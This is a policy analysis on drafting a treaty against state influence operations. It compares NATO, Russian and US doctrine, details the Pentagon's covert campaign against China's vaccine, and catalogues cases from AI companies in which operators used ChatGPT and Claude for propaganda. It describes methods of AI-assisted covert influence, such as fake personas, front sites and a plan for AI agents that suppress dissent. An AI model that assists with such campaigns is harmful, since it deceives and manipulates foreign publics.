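In public, NATO usually presents cognitive warfare as something its adversaries do. In *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024), NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's ideas about future war, described a threat from “lies and manipulation” and presented its own concept as a defence. The alliance still used similar language in 2026, when a session at the NATO Defense College's *Conference of Commandants 2026* covered how to “deter and defend in the cognitive domain”.

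NATO's own specialists have sometimes been blunter. The foreword to *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report by the alliance's chief scientist, calls for investment in the ability to “defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare”. A few pages later, the report describes NATO's own studies as taking a “purely defensive posture”. Both statements can be true, because research on how manipulation works is useful to attackers and defenders. But outsiders cannot check whether the studies are purely defensive, because NATO had released only six of the twenty research activities the report lists. The report carries a disclaimer that it is not NATO's official position.

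Krewson (2025), the official who led the work on NATO's concept, goes further in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*. She argues that the alliance must learn to “contest” as well as defend, and that telling the truth will not be enough to win. She does not propose that NATO lie, and believes democracies can develop cognitive strategies that respect their own principles. However, she was giving her personal opinion and did not explain which methods those principles would rule out.

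Allied doctrine is more authoritative than either text, and a treaty would affect it more directly. Under *AJP-10.1*, its 2023 doctrine for information operations, NATO seeks to influence people's attitudes and behaviour in every type of campaign, including “peacetime military engagement”. The doctrine defines an audience as anyone whose interpretation of events and later behaviour may affect the outcome, and the general public is one of its three categories of audience. In the UK Ministry of Defence's short summary of the doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023), the central idea is to “design all our activities around influencing attitudes and behaviours”.

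NATO's doctrine covers persuading villagers to support a peacekeeping force and explaining a naval patrol to neighbouring countries. It doesn't imply that the alliance plans to deceive the public in peacetime. But a treaty that prohibited states, or only military organisations, from trying to change what foreigners believe would prohibit the alliance's basic method. The chief scientist's report defines psychological operations as planned communication with “approved audiences” to influence their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. Approval is an internal safeguard, and the definition doesn't require the audience to know who is speaking.

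NATO covers deception in a separate manual, the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2023). Armies have long misled enemy commanders about where they will attack, and no ally would sign a text that put this practice in doubt. NATO doctrine covers only what allies do through NATO. Their intelligence services and national commands remain under national law, so a promise by the alliance to stay on the defensive would not stop a member from running its own covert campaign.

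### Russia

Russian strategists use “information confrontation” to mean a contest with a technical side, aimed at networks and data, and a psychological side, aimed at people. They treat it as normal between rival states, continuing in peacetime and intensifying in a crisis. Western armed forces have tended to separate cyber operations from persuasion, and peace from war, so Russian and Western negotiators may mean different things even by “an operation”.

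Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists developing forces and means for information confrontation among the tasks in equipping the armed forces, and its 2016 information security doctrine also mentions such forces. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper on the armed forces' work in the information space defines information war to include mass psychological manipulation of a population, in almost the same words as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's agreement. The paper also commits the Russian military to non-interference in other states' affairs. All three documents describe hostile information activity mainly as something Russia has to resist, and none of them sets out a plan to run fake accounts abroad.

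Western writers most often quote a less official text. In February 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, then the new chief of the General Staff, published an article with a diagram showing information confrontation in every phase of a conflict, from its hidden origins to the settlement. He was largely describing what he thought Western governments had done in the Arab revolutions, although many readers took the article as a Russian plan. But if he believed that Russia's rivals fought this way, he also had a reason to copy them.

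Krewson's example of Russian practice is Syria. After the chemical attack on Ghouta in August 2013, she writes, Russian media, diplomats, proxies and botnets spread doubt about who was responsible, and Washington “hesitated” and then accepted a deal that Russia had brokered. The example is useful because it shows open and covert sources repeating the same doubts, so a rule against concealment would have covered only some of them. It is weaker evidence that the campaign changed American policy, because Britain's parliament had voted against military action and Barack Obama had turned to a reluctant Congress, which are sufficient reasons for hesitation. Her list of outlets also includes Sputnik, which Russia did not launch until late 2014.

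### The United States

In 2010 the Pentagon replaced the term “psychological operations” with “military information support operations” because, according to a memo quoted in The Intercept (2024), the old name suggested manipulation and deceit although the activities “rely on truthful information, credibly conveyed”. In December 2025 the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the old name, partly to “revive the warrior ethos”. It defines the operations as conveying “selected information and indicators” to foreign audiences, including governments, groups and individuals, to influence their emotions, reasoning and behaviour. The definition does not require the information to be true or the sponsor to be disclosed, and it treats the two names as interchangeable.

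American texts are equally plain about peacetime use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes operations in the information environment during “competition below armed conflict” as well as in war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* allows deception planners to target military “or other” decision makers, and has a section on forms of deception that the law of war prohibits.

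The *Joint Concept for Competing*, a 2023 paper by the Joint Staff, is more aggressive. It calls for the armed forces to act “proactively to subvert” and to impose costs on an adversary's interests, including its civil society and institutional processes, according to long excerpts in Small Wars Journal. The Pentagon did not release the paper, but a spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that a copy posted online was authentic. A joint concept proposes how forces should develop and has less authority than doctrine. A Russian or Chinese delegate would still certainly read the passage aloud at a negotiation, because Western governments accuse Russia of subverting other countries' civil society.

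The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted systems of AI agents, which work with little human instruction, to “increase the scale of influence operations”. The software would scan online discussion, reply to posts, “suppress dissenting arguments” and create source material to cite in support of friendly arguments. It would also look into the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit American messages, and use what it finds to write messages aimed at them. Planners would test campaigns beforehand on simulated societies.

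A spokesman answered that humans oversee all the command's AI tools and that its operations do not target the American public. American law and Pentagon policy generally protect Americans from military propaganda, but they do not protect foreigners, the people a treaty would cover. William Marcellino of RAND told The Intercept that Chinese and Russian campaigns probably made large-scale AI responses necessary. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied to this kind of argument that offensive and defensive uses are “two sides of the same coin”. Khlaaf's point is hard to dispute when drafting a treaty, because an inspector who found such a system could not tell from the software whether its owner meant to start a campaign or answer one.

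### The Pentagon's campaign against China's vaccine

The best-documented American operation of recent years departed far from the 2010 memo's “truthful information”. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) drew on interviews with more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and military contractors. It found that the US military began the campaign in spring 2020. At the time, Chinese officials were suggesting without evidence that an American soldier had brought Covid to Wuhan, and China was offering masks and vaccines to poorer countries.

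Soldiers and contractors at a base in Tampa, Florida, ran fake accounts that posed as Filipinos. Reuters identified at least 300 on X, most of them created in the summer of 2020 and built around a Tagalog slogan meaning “China is the virus”. The operators used them to attack Chinese masks, test kits and later the Sinovac vaccine, the first to reach the Philippines. A separate US command told Muslim audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and might therefore be forbidden. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pig products, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible in any case. A senior officer involved told Reuters that “we weren't looking at this from a public health perspective”.

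At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. They could once have blocked it, because the Pentagon used to need an embassy's approval for peacetime psychological operations in the embassy's host country. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the diplomats when acting against China or Russia. Congress explicitly authorised clandestine military influence operations outside areas of active hostilities the same year. That law was public, but a researcher who had read only the published manuals would have missed Esper's order.

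Facebook warned the Pentagon about the accounts in summer 2020 and complained to the White House early in 2021. That spring the National Security Council ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging, but Reuters found such posts as late as April and other deceptive Covid messages into the summer. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, and vaccination in the Philippines was slow, but many Filipinos already distrusted China, and distrusted vaccines after a dengue programme went wrong.

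When the campaign was exposed, Washington admitted part of it and denied part. A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document dated 25 June 2024 in which the Pentagon admitted to Manila that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy, conceded “some missteps” and said it had stopped in August 2021. The Pentagon's spokesman nevertheless said that an initial review had found the military “not responsible” for the Philippine posts that Reuters had cited, and he would not say whether contractors had written them. Imee Marcos, head of the Philippine Senate's foreign relations committee, asked whether the campaign had broken international law and whether her country had any legal recourse.

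The Pentagon also withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats, and restricted psychological operations aimed at “broad population messaging”. But an internal audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, and in February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue clandestine influence work. The Pentagon had apparently decided that the anti-vaccine message was a mistake but that covert influence was still worth paying for.

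### How far doctrine predicts practice

A sceptic could conclude from the vaccine campaign that reading doctrine is not worth a drafter's time. Governments publish doctrine partly for foreign readers, so they have good reason to describe their own operations as truthful or defensive. Doctrine can also overstate what an army can do, as some PLA writing on mind superiority probably does.

Another difficulty is that militaries run only some of the operations. According to Reuters, Donald Trump authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false online identities to turn Chinese opinion against the government, and no one would have predicted that from a military manual. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi appears to have come from Chinese law enforcement, and Dark Clark from a private Russian network.

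These are good reasons not to treat doctrine as evidence of restraint, but it still helps predict what a government will say in negotiations. If a government publicly defends a practice, trains officers in it and funds it, its diplomats will probably have instructions to protect it. Laws, contracts and procurement lists are better evidence because they commit money or authority, so the 2019 American law is a better guide than the 2010 memo to what Washington wants to keep. Such records are much easier to find in the United States than in Russia or China, so a comparison of all four will make American practice look unusually open, and perhaps unusually bad.

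### What each would probably refuse to ban

The positions in the last row below are inferred from published texts and past conduct. No government has stated them in a negotiation on such a treaty.

| | China | NATO as an alliance | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime use | Yes, in the three warfares | Yes, in all types of campaign | Yes, as a continuous contest | Yes, in doctrine and law |
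| Covertness | Much open work; texts on mass persuasion leave room for covert work | Deception doctrine for military operations; no open sponsor in the chief scientist's definition of psychological operations | Little in official texts; extensive in practice | Congress authorised clandestine operations in 2019 |
| Civilian audiences | Yes, foreign public opinion | Yes, the public is a category of audience | Yes, on the psychological side | Yes, foreign groups and individuals |
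| AI | Officers hope to use deepfakes and translation | Mainly discussed as a threat and a research subject | No stated role in the documents above | Special operations forces want AI agents to run campaigns at scale |
| Would probably refuse to ban (inference) | State media abroad, legal and diplomatic campaigns, and anything aimed at Taiwan | Open persuasion in peacetime, and deception of enemy forces | State broadcasting, and deniable work through proxies | Clandestine operations against rival states and armed groups |

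China could sign a ban on covert campaigns in “another State” and maintain that it did not cover Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. The leaked GoLaxy documents describe a Chinese company's AI propaganda system, whose targets include Taiwan and Hong Kong. Taiwan's supporters would want a definition that protected its voters without requiring anyone to recognise Taiwan as a state.

Russia's likely position is the hardest to infer, because its diplomats have asked for a binding treaty for years while its operators have kept running covert campaigns. Moscow may sincerely want protection from Western-funded media and activist groups, which it considers a greater danger than fake accounts. If so, it would ask for limits on open foreign support for journalists and civil society, and NATO governments would refuse. It might also accept a ban on covert operations, expecting that nobody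 could prove its proxies had broken it.

The United States and other NATO governments could more easily promise not to deceive the general public than not to deceive an enemy. Andrew Lohn, a former White House official, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers wrongly believed a raid would come by helicopter on Wednesday rather than by boat on Tuesday night. An exception for that kind of military deception would do little to weaken the treaty. It would be harder to accommodate the American interest in clandestine campaigns aimed at a rival's population, which the CIA has run in China and Congress has authorised the military to conduct.

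The easiest concession for governments may be a ban on covert campaigns that discourage people from using approved medicines during an epidemic. The Pentagon has already disowned such a campaign, and Sinovac's spokeswoman condemned it in Chinese media. China might still want the ban to exclude claims about where a disease came from, because the US Justice Department has accused Chinese intelligence operatives of using fake accounts to blame a US Army laboratory for Covid. The ban would have covered the Pentagon campaign's posts about pork gelatin, though Reuters doesn't mention generative AI in describing them. It would not cover influence campaigns aimed at elections.

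## Assemble the documented cases of state use of AI

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described nine influence cases involving its AI model, Claude. Only some of the operators worked for a government. One was a marketer in Kenya who produced tweets praising the energy minister in batches of 50, apparently for other Kenyans to read, which no treaty on foreign influence would cover. Drafters can test a proposed clause against the cases that involve a state, or might, by checking which of those campaigns it would have prohibited.

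### The Breakout Scale

Companies usually measure an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the British investigator Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI and worked on its threat reports. The scale has six categories:

- Category One: the content stays within one community on one platform.
- Category Two: the content appears on several platforms without catching on, or spreads to new communities on a single platform.
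- Category Three: the content appears on several platforms, and real users there pick it up.
- Category Four: media outside the social networks, such as newspapers or radio stations, repeat it.
- Category Five: politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it carries a call to violence.

The scale measures how far a message travelled, which is easier to observe than whether anyone believed it. Dark Clark presumably reached Category Five because a Polish politician responded to the story about the Peruvian schools. If Poland had then adopted the entry ban he suggested, the operation might have reached Category Six. A tribunal could not determine from either rating whether Peruvians or Poles had come to think worse of Ukraine.

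Raters also apply the categories unevenly. Anthropic put a French advertising agency's network of fake news sites in Category Two because it found no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the channels that carried them. By Nimmo's definitions, the Bangladeshi case also looks like Category Two. If a treaty used Category Three as its threshold of harm, a judgement like this would decide whether a state had broken it.

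### The case file

| Operation | Who ran it, and how sure investigators were | What the AI did | What people did | Target | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| “Cyber special operations” | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports; refused to plan a campaign | Mass posting, forgery, false complaints about accounts | Chinese dissidents; Sanae Takaichi | Unclear; the user's files describe thousands of accounts |
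| Data Center Bandwagon | Likely a private Chinese company with provincial government clients | Comments and images | Ran fake American personas | Americans; Chinese people abroad | Little engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs | Likely Chinese; institution unknown | Comments and cartoons | Ran fake accounts | The US, Italy, Japan, Taiwan | Category One |
| International Burke Institute | Very likely run from Russia; owner unknown | Promotional posts, logos | Copied academic work, built a website | The US and Europe | Low Category Three |
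| Dark Clark | Run from Russia; possible link to Politology | Mainly internal reports; some fakes | Hired researchers, impersonated officials | Latin America | Category Five |
| Bogus Bylines | Run from Iran; apparently a contractor | Polished articles, pitches and comments | Ran seven personas, approached editors | Readers of foreign-affairs sites | Category Four for articles, Two for comments |
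| Radio Lengo Songo | Politology; “Russian state-directed” | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Chose the line, broadcast it | Central African Republic | Category Four |
| Russian state media desks | High confidence that state outlets used the output | Articles, translation, captions | Chose stories, published them | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, RT's global audience | Varied; one matched post had about 2,000 views |
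| Iranian propaganda bodies | Three named state institutions | Plans, manuals, personas, translation | Ran activists, paid for promotion | Iranians and foreigners | Category Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | High confidence in a link to UAE officials | Reports, testimony, profiles | Funded about 300 fake accounts | Muslim Brotherhood, UN bodies, European politicians | Category Three |
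| Doppelgänger | Two Moscow firms; the US alleges Kremlin direction | Comments, translation, website copy | Cloned newspaper websites | Europe and North America | No higher than Category Two in May 2024 |
| GoLaxy | A Chinese company, which denies it | Profiles and tailored posts, on paper | Unclear | Hong Kong, Taiwan | Unmeasured |

### Cases that lead to a government

Among the cases Anthropic has documented, the strongest link between an AI user and a state is in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker there produced daily news for Radio Lengo Songo, a station set up in 2017 by the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company. The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that attacked France and the local opposition. Claude also wrote employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to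 “Russia and its contingent”, and recommended which staff to dismiss. It refused to name real people as militants. Naming them could have made them targets for the security forces.

Anthropic connected the operator to Politology, the successor to Prigozhin's influence networks. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes leaked documents obtained by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. According to the documents, Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. The research group INPACT also found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the country. INPACT had given Anthropic the tip that started the company's inquiry, so the two investigations were not wholly independent. Still, three kinds of evidence support the link (a leak, invoices and a company's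 logs), and few other cases have as many. The Category Four rating is less secure because it has to rest on the other local outlets that carried the material, since a broadcast on the operation's own station hardly counts as a breakout.

Anthropic also removed four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election. Several Russian and Moldovan outlets then ran versions of the same stories, which made them look independently confirmed. A second, a contractor, wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service and supplied content to a Telegram channel that posed as independent commentary. A third, a staff member at a state-owned outlet, had Claude write screen captions, voiceovers and headlines.

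Any definition would probably cover some of these users and not others. Newsrooms in many countries use AI for captions, and viewers of a labelled state channel can know whose captions they are reading, but the Telegram channel hid its source. The claims about Sandu are the hardest to classify because openly Russian outlets published them. The deception was that the claims were false and appeared to be separately confirmed.

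Anthropic needed less inference to identify the Iranian users. They hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude where they worked. Anthropic checked this against public sources and named three institutions, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry. One team at a seminary in Mashhad managed dozens of activists and paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, another user's operation attributed false claims to RAND and Brookings. The group planned to work in 20 languages, but much of the distribution Anthropic observed was to Iranians at home. A treaty on foreign influence would not cover that part.

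The targets in the Emirati case included a UN body, and a treaty clause that protected only “another State” would not obviously cover deceiving one. A single operator gave Claude a standing instruction describing a campaign to “dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally”, and prepared files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticised the United Arab Emirates (UAE) over Sudan. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as apparently independent witnesses, taking care that neither speech mentioned the UAE. Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its overview describes testimony delivered in a live session, while the case study presents delivery as the operator's goal and says the company could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

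OpenAI's largest Chinese case rests on reports from one law enforcement user. According to OpenAI, they described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, which filed abusive complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed and impersonated American officials to frighten critics. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of this, but CyberScoop points out that there was evidence of only one account used by the agency. Much of the described work was intimidation. A forged letter that scares an exile into silence may be worse than a misleading post, but it isn't an attempt to persuade a foreign audience, so drafters would have to decide whether it belongs in the same treaty.

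Western governments have built their most detailed public case against Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that since 2022 has copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled them with invented articles. The EU and the United States imposed sanctions on the Moscow firms Social Design Agency and Structura, or on their managers. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains and alleged that Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's administration, had directed the work. An AI company could not have established Kiriyenko's role. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) describes four clusters of accounts working for Doppelgänger, with methods different enough to suggest separate teams. One cluster wrote short comments in five languages.

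### Fronts with uncertain owners

In Dark Clark, people did most of the publicly visible work. A fake persona called Mia Clark hired the Social Research Center's unwitting researchers and paid their salaries. The researchers published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, for the centre, which said it studied India's relations with Latin America. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this the “most complex attempt to run a front identity” it had disrupted.

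The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, so a prohibition limited to AI-generated messages would not cover most of the highest-rated operation among these cases. A prohibition on false statements would also not cover honest research by the centre's staff, even though the centre itself was fake.

Some evidence suggests that Politology ran Dark Clark. Lautman writes that Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, and took credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology. One was a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But the operators habitually claimed other people's successes, so they may have belonged to Politology or may only have wanted their superiors to think they had done its work.

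Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed together with Dark Clark, used fictitious journalists to place articles with roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, Antoniuk reports. The operators' social media comments attracted little notice. This fits OpenAI's observation across its cases that operations spread further when they place material in real media than when they rely on fake accounts. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public account information placed the account in Iran, according to The Straits Times.

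The International Burke Institute used real scholars' names to appear authoritative. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website credited to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong person. The site also published an index of national “sovereignty” that favored Russia. OpenAI's models generated posts promoting the site and logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but not the articles or the index. The larger channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

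OpenAI found that the promoters were very likely in Russia. It also saw traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected. The institute rejected the press coverage in an unsigned statement. That statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. If these people were sincere, they would be in much the same position as Mia Clark's researchers.

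In some cases, the evidence covers only planning. The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* reports that users linked to the Rybar network asked ChatGPT to draft proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. A proposal shows intent but may never get a sponsor, and a treaty clause that prohibits only "conducting" an operation would not apply to it.

### Influence for hire

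Governments often hire firms to run influence operations, which makes it harder to prove who ordered them. According to OpenAI, the people behind the Data Center Bandwagon comments probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, for provincial governments. They posed as immigrants, students, mothers and investors living in the United States, and asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the price of electricity capacity. The Tech and Tariffs users wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one called the accounts a “water army”, a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. They wanted cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. This suggests a political client, but OpenAI could not identify one.

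The leaked GoLaxy documents are rare evidence from a supplier. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicised about 400 pages of them in August 2025. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses models such as DeepSeek to write posts suited to each profile. GoLaxy grew out of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the documents refer to work on Hong Kong's 2020 security law and Taiwan's 2024 election. They also list profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, though the researchers found no sign of a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or working on elections. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to offer but weaker evidence of what it did, because firms exaggerate their products.

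Commercial suppliers elsewhere work for clients with conflicting politics. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a firm that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for at least four campaigns and used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or reply to a post. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with state clients but could not confirm that any client was a state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) then linked the firm to A2Z, an operation that had switched to Claude after OpenAI disrupted it the year before.

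LKM Company, the French agency in Anthropic's 2026 file, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers. Many of the articles supported the Congolese government in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. A Turkish company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, managed about 1,000 fake accounts for a platform aimed at Malaysian voters. One request was to generate a million artificial views for Malaysia's prime minister. If the client was Malaysian, the operation was foreign only because the contractor was Turkish.

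### How far to trust the companies

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see an operation after it goes live and relies on platforms, journalists and other researchers from then on. Google can follow some operations further because it owns both the Gemini models and YouTube, where it removes influence channels. Its threat researchers reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of influence operators' use of Gemini, for tasks such as research, translation and drafting. But that figure covers only one American product.

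Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel ones it found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. Nobody can therefore estimate from published cases what share of operations are Russian or what share succeed. Many of the published operations reached few people. This may be because AI-written propaganda persuades few people, or only because the company banned the accounts before the operators had built an audience.

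Many operations have also not been traced to a government. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, four have been traced to a government or its institutions: the Central African radio station, the Russian state media desks, the Iranian bodies and the Emirati campaign. The other five involve firms, party supporters or an exiled opposition movement. A clause that binds only states and their agents would therefore cover fewer operations than the headline totals include.

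OpenAI had a direct stake in the campaigns it exposed in June 2026. It needs data centres, and one campaign encouraged opposition to them. Accounts apparently connected to the other, Tech and Tariffs, falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI called the data centres a foundation of American technological leadership and compared the attacks on itself with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth mining companies. Its models had not written the posts about stolen data. OpenAI linked those posts to Tech and Tariffs by how the accounts reposted one another, and others can check this link only from the posts that survive.

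Even so, OpenAI could have exaggerated the threat more than it did. It reported that most posts got little or no engagement, rated the operation Category One and admitted that it could not identify the institution behind it. X had suspended the accounts on its own judgement. These facts make it believable that the network was fake, but they give less support to OpenAI's suggestion that the campaign served Beijing's industrial strategy. That suggestion rests mainly on the campaign's timing and its resemblance to the rare-earth cases.

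### The few Western cases

No operation in the table has a NATO government as its known client. There are cases involving the United States and its partners, but outside researchers and journalists supplied much of the evidence. In 2022 the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a covert pro-Western network aimed mainly at the Middle East and Central Asia. The network used AI-generated faces for some of its fake personas, and most of its posts got no more than a handful of likes. Meta later linked it to people associated with the US military.

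The case of the Israeli firm STOIC shows that an AI company's account of an influence operation can omit a state client. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that OpenAI found STOIC generating pro-Israel articles and comments about Gaza, as well as comments against India's governing party. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's diaspora ministry had commissioned STOIC to influence American lawmakers, on a budget of about $2 million. The ministry denied this. In 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 X accounts that used AI-generated material to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. It judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a closely supervised contractor.

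The small number of such cases may understate how often Western governments use AI this way. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had contracts with the Pentagon, and the team that bans suspicious accounts might never notice an agency using a model under contract on a government network. The number is also not proof that the companies protect their own side, since OpenAI exposed STOIC, and Anthropic exposed a French agency and officials of the UAE, a close American partner. Russian and Chinese negotiators would still have good reason to object to test cases drawn only from company reports. Drafters could partly meet that objection by adding the 2022 American network and the two Israeli cases.

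## Choose whether to prohibit falsehood, coercion or deception

A treaty could prohibit spreading falsehoods, coercing another state or deceiving an audience about who is speaking, and the choice determines most of what the treaty covers. The campaigns on record were objectionable for different reasons. The Pentagon spread a claim about Chinese vaccines that Sinovac denied. The Chinese comments about electricity bills made an arguable point, but under false American identities. The attackers who hit Moldova's voter-registration system were interfering with the vote itself, so they didn't need to persuade anybody.

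### A ban on false statements

A clause against falsehood could be very short:

*A State shall not spread information that it knows to be false among the public of another State in order to influence political debate there.*

Most people already think that governments shouldn't lie to people in other countries about those countries' politics, and under a ban on such lies, an accuser would not have to show that the lie changed anything. A tribunal could also split the question in two, as the Council of Europe experts do when they analyse disinformation. The objective element is whether the information is false and could cause harm, and the subjective element is what the speaker knew and intended.

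A clause that prohibits only false content does not cover damaging material that is true. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from American Democrats and released them through fronts, including an invented Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. Most of the emails were genuine, so publishing them would not have breached the clause. The Russian officers did lie about the source, but a clause prohibiting that kind of deception would look quite different. The Council of Europe experts accept that true information, like false information, can be used to manipulate people.

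A ban on falsehood would also require somebody to rule on what is true. In a transcript of United Nations talks on information security, a delegate listed facts missing from the previous day's Russian statement, called the statement an attempt at disinformation and formally reported it to the chair. The chair thanked the speaker and moved to the next item. Under a treaty with a falsehood clause, the chair or some other body would have had to decide in front of both governments which one was right.

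Courts with far more authority than a treaty committee have been cautious about punishing falsehood. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that protecting voters from misinformation was a legitimate aim, but found that Ukraine had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him for spreading false information during a presidential election. In *Kita v. Poland* (2008), it ruled for a man whom a Polish court had fined over allegedly false election statements, partly because he had made some of his unfounded statements in good faith. Both cases concerned individuals, and a state that runs fake accounts abroad has a much weaker claim to free speech. But a state could still plead good faith, and its accuser would need evidence of what its officials believed.

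Drafters could avoid most of these difficulties by prohibiting only a narrow class of lies:

*A State shall not spread information that it knows to be false about when, where or how people in another State may vote.*

Here the electoral authority has published the correct information before anyone breaks the rule. It is also easier to prove that operators knew a claim was false, because they can hardly plead a mistake if they keep posting the wrong date after officials have corrected it. Extending the list is risky. Forged government letters seem an obvious addition because the ministry concerned can say whether it wrote them, but a ministry embarrassed by a genuine leak may call it a forgery.

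Russia and the United States could probably both accept the narrow clause, because neither would want to defend sending voters to the wrong place. But the clause covers little. As far as published accounts show, none of the twelve operations in the case file relied mainly on false voting instructions.

### What the Nicaragua judgment settled

A coercion clause would restate the customary rule of non-intervention for this subject:

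*A State shall not use an influence operation to coerce another State in matters which that State may decide freely.*

The leading authority on the rule against intervention is a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The court ruled that the United States had broken the rule in the early 1980s by arming and financing the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that a prohibited intervention must concern a matter that a state may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy, and must use “methods of coercion”. The judges called coercion the “very essence” of prohibited intervention and said that it was “particularly obvious” when a state uses force or supports an armed group.

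The court defined only the parts of the rule that it needed to settle the dispute, so it did not say how far coercion extends beyond force. Both sides of today's argument can therefore cite the judgment. The court treated even the supply of money to the contras as intervention, which helps those who want to include methods short of violence. But the money went to an armed group that wanted to overthrow the government, so the finding is only a limited guide to cases where an outside power pays for social media posts.

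The court also relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1970. When the Assembly adopted the declaration's forerunner in 1965, the United States called it “only a statement of political intention”. The United States made no such statement in 1970, and the judges took this as evidence that it accepted the principles as law.

The declaration denies every state the right to intervene in another's affairs “directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever”. It then condemns “all other forms of interference” against a state's political, economic and cultural elements, but a later sentence refers to measures “to coerce another State”. Governments can therefore cite the declaration to support either a wide rule against interference or a narrower one against coercion.

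The main advantage of a coercion clause is that states have already accepted the principle. At the UN working group's final session in 2025, France wanted governments to implement the existing cyber norms before developing more, and the United States strongly agreed, according to Digital Watch, a service that follows internet diplomacy. Estonia, New Zealand and Canada had similar concerns. These states would find it easier to accept a restatement of existing law than a new prohibition. The clause also wouldn't restrict ordinary diplomacy, since criticising a foreign government doesn't coerce it.

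### Where governments disagree about election disinformation

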